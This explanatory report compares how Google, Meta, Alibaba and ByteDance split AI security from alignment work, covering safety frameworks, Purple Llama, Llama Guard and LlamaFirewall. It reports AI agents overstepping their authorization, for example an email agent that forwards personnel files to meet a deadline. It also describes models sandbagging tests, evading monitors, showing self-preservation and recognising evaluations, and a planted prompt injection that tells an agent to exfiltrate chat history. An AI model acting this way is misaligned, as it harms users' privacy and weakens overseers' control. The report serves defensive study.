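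Google also has a commercial interest in SAIF becoming a common standard. Curry and Beanish match SAIF's controls to Google Cloud services, and a coalition standard built from those controls would suit the same services.

Some of the coalition's board members have gone further than SAIF. In an update from the Coalition for Secure AI (2025), they describe agents as a new kind of insider threat and call for monitoring that can identify "potential prompt injection or misalignment". They also write that the AI and security communities have traditionally been separate and should no longer be. The coalition is made up of security specialists, so this shows that misalignment can interest people outside alignment teams.

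### DeepMind's alignment team

Rohin Shah leads the AGI Safety & Alignment team at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work. In April 2025, DeepMind researchers divided the risks of such systems into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

Misuse has its usual meaning in this scheme, but misalignment covers only cases in which the system knowingly does something harmful that its developers did not intend. If the system doesn't know its action will cause harm, the researchers call it a mistake. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems, so changing any one of them would not prevent the harm.

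The researchers focused on misuse and misalignment, which need different defences. Against misuse, they would identify a model's dangerous capabilities early and keep them away from people who might abuse them. This involves protecting the model's weights, restricting access, monitoring use and training the model to refuse.

Google researchers proposed two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model, for example through amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. The second uses monitoring and access control to limit the damage if that training fails.

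Much of the second line is security work, and the two sides cooperate on it. In June 2026, Shah and Flynn both spoke to Fortune about a plan that treats the company's own agents as potential rogue insiders (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*). But the first line still requires people who can change how a model learns.

### Misalignment in the Frontier Safety Framework

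Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April 2026. It was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The framework covers only significant and severe harm and leaves other risks to Google's wider safety practices.

The framework sets critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google added no safeguards. Three levels cover misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation), and two cover models that greatly accelerate or fully automate AI research. Version 3.1 also introduces lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

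One of the two tracked levels, which Google calls Stealth and Situational Awareness, is about misalignment. A model reaches it when it can discover and use details of its own situation, and get around basic oversight, well enough that, without additional safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control."

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, treated its misalignment levels as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting misalignment risk. Version 3.1 requires periodic assessments of the remaining misalignment risk for any model that reaches the new level. These can consider the model's tendencies, its capabilities and how well Google's defences would contain it. Google may accept the model if safeguards have reduced the risk enough, or if it judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies.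 The second judgement depends heavily on how reliable alignment tests are.

Google is ahead of Microsoft in having a threshold for loss of control, which Microsoft's framework defines without setting a threshold. But Google's threshold is vague. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer who otherwise considers the new version an improvement objects that it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached the threshold.

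### Internal use and the unnamed decision-maker

A misaligned model could do damage before any customer sees it, because Google's employees may already be using it. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. Version 3.1 of the framework instead refers to "high-risk internal deployments", in which employees use a model for work that could enable severe harm, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research.

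For the misalignment and AI research levels, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before such internal use and before an external release. Safeguards could include limits on the model's access, monitoring of its written reasoning, audits and alignment training. If a model reaches one of the two critical levels for AI research, its developers also need a safety case, which is an argument that the risk is now acceptable, made in a form others can assess.

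Google can develop a model further and put it to ordinary internal use without this review of its deployment safeguards. For the misuse levels, the review applies only to external deployment. This is fairly reasonable if the danger comes from outsiders, but it leaves Google relying on existing background checks and access restrictions to guard against misuse by employees.

Google gives release authority to "the appropriate governance function", which it never names. In the governance section, which is one short paragraph, Google mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating disagreements. The reviewer complains that the section doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Microsoft at least gives the decision to executive officers, though they can delegate it. Google's published framework doesn't show whether Shah's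 team or Flynn's could stop a launch.

### The leaked folder in both frameworks

The email agent that forwarded personnel files to get a background check finished by Friday would fall under two of SAIF's risks, sensitive data disclosure for the result and rogue actions for how it happened. Google divides rogue actions into malicious ones, such as an agent following instructions hidden in an invoice, and accidental ones, "sometimes known as misalignment". The email agent's action would count as accidental because no attacker was involved.

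Google attributes accidental rogue actions to mistakes in planning, reasoning or sensing the environment, and gives the example of an agent that emails the wrong "Mike". DeepMind's researchers would call that a mistake, and would reserve "misalignment" for an agent that knew it was doing something its developers did not intend. The two problems need different fixes, since a better address book would help an agent that confused two people named Mike but not one that knowingly broke a rule against sharing files.

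SAIF's three agent controls would probably prevent the leak, or at least leave a log that helps staff find out why it happened. The model consumer, the company that built the product around the model, is responsible for all three. Google lists training as a defence against prompt injection, but not against rogue actions. A company could therefore follow this part of SAIF closely without anyone trying to change the agent's habit.

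One leaked folder would probably be too small an incident for the Frontier Safety Framework. DeepMind's researchers would first ask whether the model had reached the Stealth and Situational Awareness level. If it had, they would treat the leak as evidence about the model's tendencies, and might want to know whether it would also bypass a rule while writing Google's own security software. If it had not, the framework would require little, and the case would be left to ordinary alignment research.

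Google does such research on its models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about the company's newest frontier model, includes an alignment assessment with a section on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. "Overreach" fairly describes what the email agent did.

The frameworks overlap most on containment. Both favour restricted access, monitoring and a record of the agent's reasoning. A security analyst would use that record mainly to reconstruct an incident, while an alignment researcher would also look for signs that the agent knew about the rule and then rerun the task under varied conditions.

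SAIF's agent guidance doesn't include those experiments or set a level of misalignment risk at which a developer should withhold a model from its own employees. These omissions are understandable, since the guidance has to work for thousands of companies that will never train a frontier model, but they mean that SAIF could not replace the alignment team at a company that trains one.

### Shared leaders, separate tests

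Google's arrangement shows that a company can keep much of its AI protection in a security organization and still have an alignment team. It is weaker evidence that a security organization would create such a team by itself, because Google's alignment work developed at DeepMind, which was already an AI laboratory when Google bought it in 2014.

The leaders of the two sides work together. Flynn has worked with Shah. Anca Dragan, an alignment researcher, and Raluca Ada Popa, a computer security researcher, jointly presented Google's approach to its new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). These collaborations don't show that the same staff do both kinds of work, and Google's handling of outside reports suggests a division. Its reward programmes have paid over $430,000 for AI-related flaws, but Kotsovinos and Flynn ask people to report harmful content through the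 product's feedback button. The button records details that the company's AI Safety teams need to diagnose the model's behaviour and improve its training.

The Frontier Safety Framework also depends directly on SAIF, which Google uses to protect the weights of its most capable models. The same protections guard against both theft and a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

The Argon report has separate chapters on jailbreak resistance, loss of control and alignment. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi went through the report's 217 pages and called the model's resistance to prompt injection "world class". He also noted that Argon was much more likely than earlier models to recognize when it was being evaluated, and that the effect on the results was unclear. This is a particular problem for the alignment assessment.

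Google first gave Argon to a limited group of cyber defenders. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards against misuse and prompt injection, its monitoring for misalignment, and the isolated environments in which agents run before offering the model to everyone. Security and alignment concerns thus both affected the timing of the wider release, which is better evidence of their influence than an organization chart. However, Google did not name the person or committee that would decide when the safeguards were good enough.

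## Meta: Purple Llama and the tools of security and integrity work

Purple Llama is a collection of free tools and tests for developers who build products on language models. Meta launched it in December 2023, when its main models were the Llama family, whose weights anyone could download. Meta can filter the inputs and outputs of a chatbot it runs itself, but developers who download Llama run it elsewhere and have to supply the filters. Meta said in *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) that it wanted to "level the playing field" for these developers.

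The name comes from cybersecurity, where a purple team combines a red team's attacks with a blue team's defenses. Meta argued in a second announcement, *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development*, that generative AI needs the same combination. The first release consisted mainly of CyberSecEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks, and Llama Guard, a guard model that screens another model's inputs and outputs. Unlike Google's SAIF, Purple Llama is software that developers can run.

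### Who made the parts

Security engineers made CyberSecEval. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) explain that offensive security engineers, whose job is to attack systems, wrote the raw material for the prompts about cyberattacks. Seven of those researchers later worked on LlamaFirewall, a 2025 addition that protects AI agents. In the acknowledgements of *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) thank Meta's AI Security, Product Security and Offensive Security groups, the GenAI Trust team and the company's Fundamental AI Research lab.

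Llama Guard has a different origin. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) give their affiliation as "GenAI at Meta", the company's generative AI organization. They thank six executive sponsors, and they thank Joseph Spisak, among others, for product and technical support. Spisak was director of product management for generative AI and also explained Purple Llama to Axios in *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023).

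The paper still has links to integrity work. Hao Ma, one of the sponsors, and Cristian Canton Ferrer, another of the people thanked, co-wrote a 2022 survey of integrity on social networks. Inan and colleagues also start from existing content moderation tools and explain why these don't quite fit. The tools treat a user's request and a model's reply as the same kind of text, and they enforce a fixed policy that a developer can't change.

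CyberSecEval and LlamaFirewall are security work. Llama Guard uses the methods of integrity work, but the people who built it belonged to the organization that built the models. "Rooted in security or integrity" accurately describes what the tools do, but is only partly accurate about where in Meta they came from.

### How CyberSecEval tests a model

The tests for insecure code use the Insecure Code Detector, a set of 189 rules for detecting 50 bad programming practices in eight languages. Bhatt and colleagues ran it over open-source code to find real mistakes, such as the use of strcpy, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the space available. For an autocomplete test, they gave a model the ten lines before the mistake and let it continue. For an instruction test, they used a language model to turn the surrounding code into a request in plain English, then gave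 that request to the model under test. A model's score was the share of its answers in which the detector found nothing wrong.

They tried this on seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. On average the models suggested vulnerable code 30% of the time, and the models that were better at coding tended to suggest it more often. Bhatt and colleagues speculate that a model that is better at learning patterns from its training data also picks up more of the insecure ones. In a sample they labelled by hand, 96% of the code the detector flagged was insecure, but the detector found only 79% of the insecure code. If those rates held for the whole test, the true average would be about 36%.

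For the cyberattack tests, the security engineers wrote openings such as "As a security analyst", requests such as "write code that", and descriptions of attack techniques, such as scanning a network for open services. A program combined these into sentences, and a Llama model made the sentences longer and more varied. This produced 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories in a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Another language model judged whether each answer would help an attacker. The seven models complied with 53% of the requests.

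The 53% is harder to interpret than the 30%. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a script for encrypting a home directory can protect someone's files or hold them to ransom, and say they therefore test openly malicious requests. But a security analyst may need to scan a network for her job, and a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Both numbers describe models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

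Meta expanded the benchmark with *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), which added tests for prompt injection and for exploiting software, and 500 prompts that ask a model to abuse a code interpreter, the tool that lets it run the code it writes. By August 2024, when the third paper appeared, the series also covered attacks that a model carries out by itself, according to the review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026).

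*Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) announced CyberSecEval 4, which added two tests of defensive work. One, which Meta developed with the security company CrowdStrike, measures how well an AI system does the work of a security operations centre. The other measures whether it can repair vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them. Across its versions, CyberSecEval tests whether a model writes insecure code, helps attackers, is vulnerable to attack or can defend other systems. None of these tests requires the tester to find out whether the model has goals of its own.

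### How Llama Guard reads a policy

Llama Guard is a version of Llama 2 that Inan and colleagues trained to classify conversations. An ordinary content classifier learns one policy during training, whereas Llama Guard receives the policy as text each time, along with the conversation, an instruction to assess either the user or the AI, and a format for the answer. The policy in the paper has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning.

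In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot tells him to go to the zoo and steal one. Llama Guard should answer "safe" if it is instructed to judge the user's message, but "unsafe", followed by the number for criminal planning, if it is instructed to judge the chatbot's reply. Developers can also use the probability that the model assigns to the first word of its answer as a score, and decide how high it must be before they block a reply.

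For training data, the researchers took opening messages from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness and had an internal version of Llama write a mix of cooperative replies and refusals. Meta's in-house red team then labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses. To stop the classifier from memorizing one policy, the researchers removed the violated category from the policy in some examples and changed the label to "safe". For example, a request for help with a burglary would be labelled "safe" under a policy that forbids only hate speech.

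A company can therefore change its rules without training a new classifier. The researchers tested this on OpenAI's moderation dataset, using a score that combines the share of violations a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Llama Guard scored 0.847 when its instructions listed OpenAI's categories and 0.872 when the instructions also included descriptions and a few examples. OpenAI's tool scored 0.856.

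On Meta's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts and OpenAI's tool scored 0.764, but the comparison favours Llama Guard because its training data was labelled by the same people under the same policy as the test set. The training and test data together included only 89 prompts about self-harm. Inan and colleagues warn that nearly all the training was in English and that Llama Guard itself might be vulnerable to prompt injection.

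The fourth version, from April 2025, can also judge images. *Meta Unveils New Advances in AI Security and Privacy Protection* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025) lists violations of privacy and intellectual property among the content the tool blocks. An integrity specialist would recognize almost everything about it, including the written rules and the worry about false alarms. It can stop a bad reply from reaching the user, but it doesn't change the model that wrote the reply.

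### Willison's criticism

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, was disappointed by the launch. In *Announcing Purple Llama*, he reported finding only one mention of prompt injection, in Meta's guide for developers. The guide wrongly described it as "attempts to circumvent content restrictions", which is closer to a jailbreak. The difference matters because the user is usually the one attempting a jailbreak but is often the victim of a prompt injection. Willison thought neither of CyberSecEval's two subjects was nearly as important as prompt injection. His hunch was that Meta's researchers had said so little about it because, like everyone else, they had no idea how to fix it.

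Meta did take up prompt injection. Four months later, researchers ran the prompt injection tests in the second CyberSecEval, and the attacks succeeded between 26% and 41% of the time, depending on the model, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*. A year after that, LlamaFirewall focused mainly on prompt injection, and its paper cites Willison in the introduction.

### LlamaFirewall's chain of checks

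LlamaFirewall monitors an agent while it works. In one example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to plan a five-day beach trip for under $2,000. An attacker has hidden a comment on a travel review site with instructions for the agent to summarize the user's chat history and send it to an outside address.

PromptGuard 2, a small and fast classifier, scans the page for typical jailbreak wording. If it flags the comment, LlamaFirewall drops the page before the agent can use it. If it doesn't, the agent may begin to summarize the chat. AlignmentCheck, a much larger language model that checks the agent's reasoning and actions, should then detect that summarizing the chat is unrelated to a beach trip and stop the agent before it sends anything. The first PromptGuard also checked for hijacked goals, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what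 the user wanted.

The third check, CodeShield, is for agents that write programs, and it addresses unsafe code that can arise without an attacker. If an agent copies an unsafe database query from a popular web page, CodeShield rejects the code until the agent writes a safer version. Its published accuracy figures, 96% and 79%, are the same as the Insecure Code Detector's, which suggests that Meta turned its testing tool into a defense. If so, CodeShield is a good example of what purple teaming can achieve.

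Chennabasappa and colleagues evaluated the two checks against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks, using recorded runs of ten language models:

| Protection | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Together the checks stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that had worked without them, but the agents completed about 10% fewer tasks. Real protection could well be lower, because the test used recorded attacks that all relied on the same basic technique, and an attacker who knew about the checks would try other wording. A run also counted as defended if either check raised an alarm at any point, apparently even after the agent had carried out the attacker's instruction. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own products, but AlignmentCheck was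 slow and still experimental when the paper came out.

### What AlignmentCheck means by alignment

AlignmentCheck compares what an agent is doing with what its user asked for. It might well have stopped the email agent that found white text in an invoice and forwarded a folder of personnel files, because forwarding them was unrelated to the user's task. It would probably not have stopped the agent that helped the blackmailer, because that agent was doing what its user wanted.

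The hardest case is the agent that sent the folder to get a background check finished by Friday. Nobody had hijacked its goal. Whether AlignmentCheck would have stopped the agent depends on whether the auditing model had access to the company's rule against sharing such files, and whether it prioritized that rule over the deadline.

Alignment researchers study more than whether an agent keeps to the user's request, and AlignmentCheck does not address goals that an agent acquired in training. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested it only against hijacking attempts. On Meta's own benchmark, it caught over 80% of these, with a false alarm rate below 4%. That result does not measure how often it would detect an agent that deceived its user for its own reasons. The method might still be useful for detecting such deception, because alignment researchers also read models' written reasoning.

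### From Llama to Muse

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models from Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), and kept its weights private. The newsletter article *Life After Llama* calls the change a significant loss for developers. Keeping the weights private also removed part of the reason for Purple Llama, since outsiders don't have to build all the filters around a model that Meta runs itself.

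It is unclear whether Meta still maintains the project. The May 2026 review describes CyberSecEval as available on GitHub, but code can stay there for years without updates. Meta has at least continued the same kinds of tests. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, covers insecure code and prompt injection.

Prompt injection was one of Muse Spark's weak points. In Meta's own comparison on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time against Muse Spark, 3.0% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.2% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta calls its results on agents a baseline for the future, because most of these attacks depend on using third-party tools in ways its released assistant could not. By 2026, other developers had made more progress against prompt injection than Willison's hunch would have suggested.

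Meta now uses integrity-style content rules in model training. The company's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that earlier models learned to handle risky scenarios one by one. For Muse Spark, Meta turned its trust and safety guidelines into testable principles and trained the model on the reasons behind them. Muse Spark is supposed to apply these principles itself, with guardrails to catch what it misses, whereas Llama Guard applied a policy to another model's output. Meta attributes the principles to "our teams" without specifying which.

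### Loss of control in the Advanced AI Scaling Framework

Meta published its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, an expanded version of its earlier Frontier AI Framework, on 8 April 2026. It adds loss of control to the risks covered, alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Meta says it evaluates how models perform with greater autonomy and whether the controls on them work, and that it deploys only models that meet the framework's standards. For Muse Spark, this meant a remaining risk of "moderate or lower" in every area.

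Meta's testers looked for two capabilities that could lead to a loss of control. The first is making pre-release tests unreliable, either by speeding up AI development beyond what Meta can evaluate or by deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous skills. The second is evading the automated systems that monitor the model. The testers then examined the model's tendencies, such as deception and resistance to being discontinued.

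Muse Spark got its rating largely because it was not capable enough to be dangerous. It struggled to pursue a hidden objective alongside its main task, and its research skills were too limited for long independent work. Its tendencies were less reassuring. On the Agentic Misalignment test, where lower is better, it scored 47.7, compared with 0 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta acknowledges some self-preservation in controlled settings and considers it acceptable for now. Meta would need a different safety argument for a more capable successor with the same tendencies.

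Apollo Research, an outside group that evaluated Muse Spark, found that the model often recognized it was being tested, at the highest rate Apollo had observed. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. In a footnote, Meta concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

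Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Meta a D+ overall. They judged several companies' efforts "entirely inadequate", including Meta's loss-of-control provisions. Meta does, however, rate a model's risk of loss of control and make its release depend on the rating.

### The alignment staff at Meta Superintelligence Labs

The Muse Spark report lists the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the AI Security Team as its authors. Meta therefore has alignment staff outside its security organization, but they share a team with the people who test for dangerous capabilities and attack the model before launch, so they are not clearly a separate alignment team. The team's name doesn't show how many members do alignment research, or whether they have time for it when there is no launch to prepare. Summer Yue is the contact for the report, which suggests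 she leads the team, but the title page lists no job titles.

The report is the best public evidence of what the team does, and much of it has little to do with attackers. The team tested Muse Spark for scheming and compared its actions with its stated beliefs. It also tested for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without properly doing the task. Muse Spark never did this on one benchmark of impossible tasks. Alignment researchers study these questions too, but the tests measure one finished model. A series of papers on how such tendencies arise in training and how to remove them would be stronger evidence of a research programme.

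In June 2026 Meta hired another group of safety specialists, the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that specialized in automated red teaming and guardrails. *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) reports that one founder, Dawn Song, became vice president of AI research. About four months later Meta let the whole group go. According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, a spokesman said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" and that MSL remained committed to safety, alignment and frontier risk.

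Song and her co-founder Bo Li were to report to Nat Friedman, an MSL executive, while the third founder was to report to the head of the Fundamental AI Research lab. They do not seem to have been part of the team behind the Muse Spark report. Their departure is weak evidence about Meta's commitment to alignment, because Virtue's products resembled LlamaFirewall more than alignment research.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. His reason was that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, which is very close to the idea of alignment behind AlignmentCheck. This gives labs a real incentive to work on alignment, but a much weaker one when the user is satisfied and the harm falls on someone else.

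Zuckerberg also said that Meta had delayed a Muse model for several months to work on safety and security. If so, someone at the company had the power to hold back a release. Neither Asianet Newsable nor Free Press Journal's *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'* reports who made the decision or whether the alignment staff had any part in it.

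## Alibaba and ByteDance: safety work split between model teams and other departments

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety twice a year, credited Alibaba with a "two-layered safety strategy", with one layer in the team that builds its Qwen models and the other in its security team. That August, news reports described a new department for AI data and *anquan* at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In October, ByteDance's model laboratory, Seed, set up a department for alignment.

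### Alibaba's two layers

On paper, Alibaba's arrangement resembles Google's, with a security organization and separate safety staff close to the models. DeepMind has researchers who study misalignment, but a model team's safety work may go no further than training its model to refuse bad requests. The phrase "model-level team" therefore doesn't show that anyone at Alibaba studies whether a model has goals of its own.

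The institute's reviewers raised Alibaba's mark for safety frameworks slightly because the company has a dedicated safety team, although it has never published a framework. Alibaba didn't return the institute's 35-question survey, which covers safety teams and how a company uses its own models internally, so the institute's description of the two layers relies on public material. That description would not reflect any reshuffle of the Qwen team after 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

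### From red teaming to takedown

Alibaba described its methods in April 2025, in the safety and governance chapter of a seven-part report on language models. Alibaba wrote the report with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a standards body under the industry ministry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* summarizes the chapter and calls such transparency rare for a major Chinese developer.

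Alibaba says its staff red-team models extensively before deploying them and have built two tools for this. Moyu simulates real deployments, which should help testers find weaknesses that appear only once a model is part of a product. RedChain generates attacks automatically, including attacks in several languages, attacks that combine text with other media, and attacks that unfold over several turns. It does much the same job as Microsoft's PyRIT.

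Most of the other measures apply once people are using the product. Alibaba keeps a library of standard questions with approved answers. If someone asks a chatbot built on Qwen a question in the library, such as a common one about a sensitive political subject, they get the approved answer. Otherwise, software screens the question for harmful or forbidden content, the model writes a reply, and the software screens the reply as well. Alibaba relies on user reports, automated detection and human reviewers to deal with bad content that still gets through.

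Alibaba based its input filter on Meta's Prompt Guard and says it reduced the number of false alarms. A tool from Meta's security work thus became part of a Chinese company's content screening, which fits Concordia AI's observation that many of the techniques are similar in both countries.

The answer library makes Alibaba's models harder to study from outside. Someone who tests the chatbot with sensitive questions may get answers that an employee approved months earlier, and so learn nothing about how the model itself tends to respond. A developer who downloads an open Qwen model gets the effects of its training but not the library or the filters. In the chapter, Alibaba and its co-authors argue that licences for open-source AI may need stricter limits on use than ordinary software licences. These limits would mainly affect people who follow licence terms.

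### Which layer does what

Concordia AI's summary attributes all these measures to Alibaba as a whole, so assigning them to the two layers takes some inference. The Qwen team almost certainly does the safety training, because it changes the model's weights. The security team probably screens questions, handles user reports and removes content, since these are typical integrity and risk control tasks.

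Red teaming could belong to either the model team or the security engineers. Simulating attacks on a deployed product sounds like security work, but the Qwen team would need the results to improve the next model. Guard models could also belong to either group. Alibaba has one called Qwen3Guard, whose name suggests that the Qwen team built it, much as Meta's generative AI organization built Llama Guard. If so, the model team is also responsible for some of the screening.

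The chapter also includes a risk matrix that Alibaba's staff use to rate applications by industry, ethical sensitivity, technical features and audience. Staff give more oversight to applications with higher ratings. An application counts as high risk if it could seriously affect public safety, privacy, social order or economic stability. The email agent that forwarded a folder of personnel files would probably qualify because it handled private data. Closer oversight might have prevented the leak, but the matrix rates the application and its setting, so two agents that behave very differently could get the same rating.

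### What Alibaba means by alignment

In Alibaba's chapter, alignment mostly means training a model to give acceptable replies. Alibaba uses the two techniques that CAICT describes, fine-tuning on good answers and training on pairs of better and worse replies. It trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. DPO measures the change against a copy of the model from before this training, to keep the model from drifting too far from what it could already do.

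Alibaba tailors its training data to Chinese regulations and culture, gives its annotators detailed rulebooks and logs their work. If a model later gives a strange answer, staff can look for the labels that may have caused it and the rule the annotator was following.

Alibaba also uses Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model criticizes and revises replies according to written principles. Alibaba's version focuses on safety, appropriateness, positivity and relevance. All four are qualities of a reply, and positivity sounds more like a content rule than a principle for how an assistant should behave when nobody is checking. A model could therefore meet all four in every conversation and still break a rule to finish a task on time.

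Concordia AI concludes that Alibaba's practices mostly serve to comply with Chinese rules, and that the chapter does not discuss catastrophic risks. Two weeks before the chapter came out, Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, had raised such risks in a presentation to Alibaba, calling existential risk more critical than national and military security.

Chinese law gives companies much stronger reasons to work on content than on misalignment. According to the Future of Life Institute, a provider that breaks the binding rules can face suspension, removal from app stores, or fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. But no binding national rule explicitly covers the risks of frontier models or prescribes how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deceptive behaviour and self-replication among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but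 it only requires testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks. A recommended national standard for evaluating alignment is still under review. A company could follow all of these rules and standards, filter content very well, and still do no research on misalignment.

### What Alibaba discloses about misalignment

The institute's reviewers praised Alibaba for being more open than its peers about its models' misalignment tendencies. This praise is hard to reconcile with the institute's evidence on Qwen 3.5 Max, the Alibaba model it assessed. The entry for tests of scheming and misalignment reads "Not Mentioned", as do the entries for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and manipulation. Meta devoted about 20 pages of its Muse Spark safety report to loss of control.

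Both findings can be true. The entries cover only the tests that a company documents for its flagship model, and Alibaba may have disclosed its models' tendencies elsewhere. If its peers are other Chinese companies, Alibaba could also compare well with them while disclosing little, since the entries for DeepSeek's V4 are just as empty. Alibaba may have run the tests, but a customer reading the model's documentation would not find the results.

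The reviewers also considered an incident at Alibaba Cloud involving "agentic behaviors without permission", and credited the company with having "properly addressed it". An alignment team would want to investigate an agent that acts without permission when nobody has hijacked it. A security team can address such an incident by blocking the route the agent used, but the Qwen team would have to find out whether training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the agent would do something similar by another route.

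The institute's harshest comment is that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" about the dangers of highly advanced AI. It gives DeepSeek and the Chinese start-up Z.ai the same advice word for word, so the comment is better evidence of how the reviewers see Chinese developers in general than of anything specific to Alibaba.

### ByteDance's department for data and *anquan*

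ByteDance builds its models in Seed and its AI products in another division, Flow. In August 2026 the Chinese business outlet 36Kr reported a new department at the same level as Seed, Flow and Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. Cheng's English version of the report, *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, calls it an "AI data and security unit", while TechNode translates the name as "AI data and safety". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either security or safety, so the department's duties are a better guide to its role than its name is.

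Wang Yinglei, also known as Adam Wang, heads the department. He previously ran platform responsibility and live streaming at TikTok. Platform responsibility sounds like integrity work, so his background fits the pattern of giving AI safety to someone who has dealt with harmful content. But Cheng quotes a person close to the company who discusses Wang's record in live streaming, once one of TikTok's biggest sources of revenue. ByteDance may have chosen him because he had run a large operation.

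The department grew partly out of a data team of about 100 people that Fu Yue, a member of TikTok's founding team, set up in 2023. The team first supported overseas products, including TikTok and Dola, the foreign version of the Doubao chatbot. Later it took on buying data and checking its quality for Seed's models. In early June 2026 ByteDance began merging it with other data teams across the company, including staff from Flow's data platform. The resulting organization has around 1,000 people, and its exact structure was still unsettled when 36Kr reported on it.

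Nearly all the reported duties concern training data. The department sets standards for data, finds and buys it, generates synthetic data, cleans it and evaluates its quality. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told Seed's staff in July that the company would "firmly reject distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). ByteDance therefore has to produce or buy more data itself, which gives it a commercial reason to put so many people on this work. For its video model Seedance, more than ten data staff often supported each algorithm engineer.

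The 2023 team included security and compliance staff, which may explain the *anquan* in the new department's name. These staff may catch poisoned data, which can matter for model safety. But Cheng's list of duties doesn't include red teaming models, studying their tendencies or deciding whether to release them. On this evidence, the department mainly supplies training data, though the account comes from unnamed sources and ByteDance had not responded to 36Kr's questions by publication.

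### Seed's own alignment department

On 13 October 2026 Chinese media reported an internal email from Seed announcing a department called "Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness". According to IT Home's *国内首家，字节 Seed 设立单独的大模型安全与对齐部门*, Yan Lin leads it and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. Seed's existing Responsible AI team and part of its Chat team were to move into the department. Wu reported to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, in mid-2025, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. If he still does, only one manager sits between Yan and the chief executive.

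The department's reported tasks are much closer to those of a Western alignment team. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* lists writing specifications for how models should behave, building safety evaluations and protective systems, training models for alignment, and monitoring risks. The department is also to prepare for models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Seed wants its models to complete tasks safely and only as their users have authorized. The email agent exceeded its user's authorization when it forwarded the whole folder.

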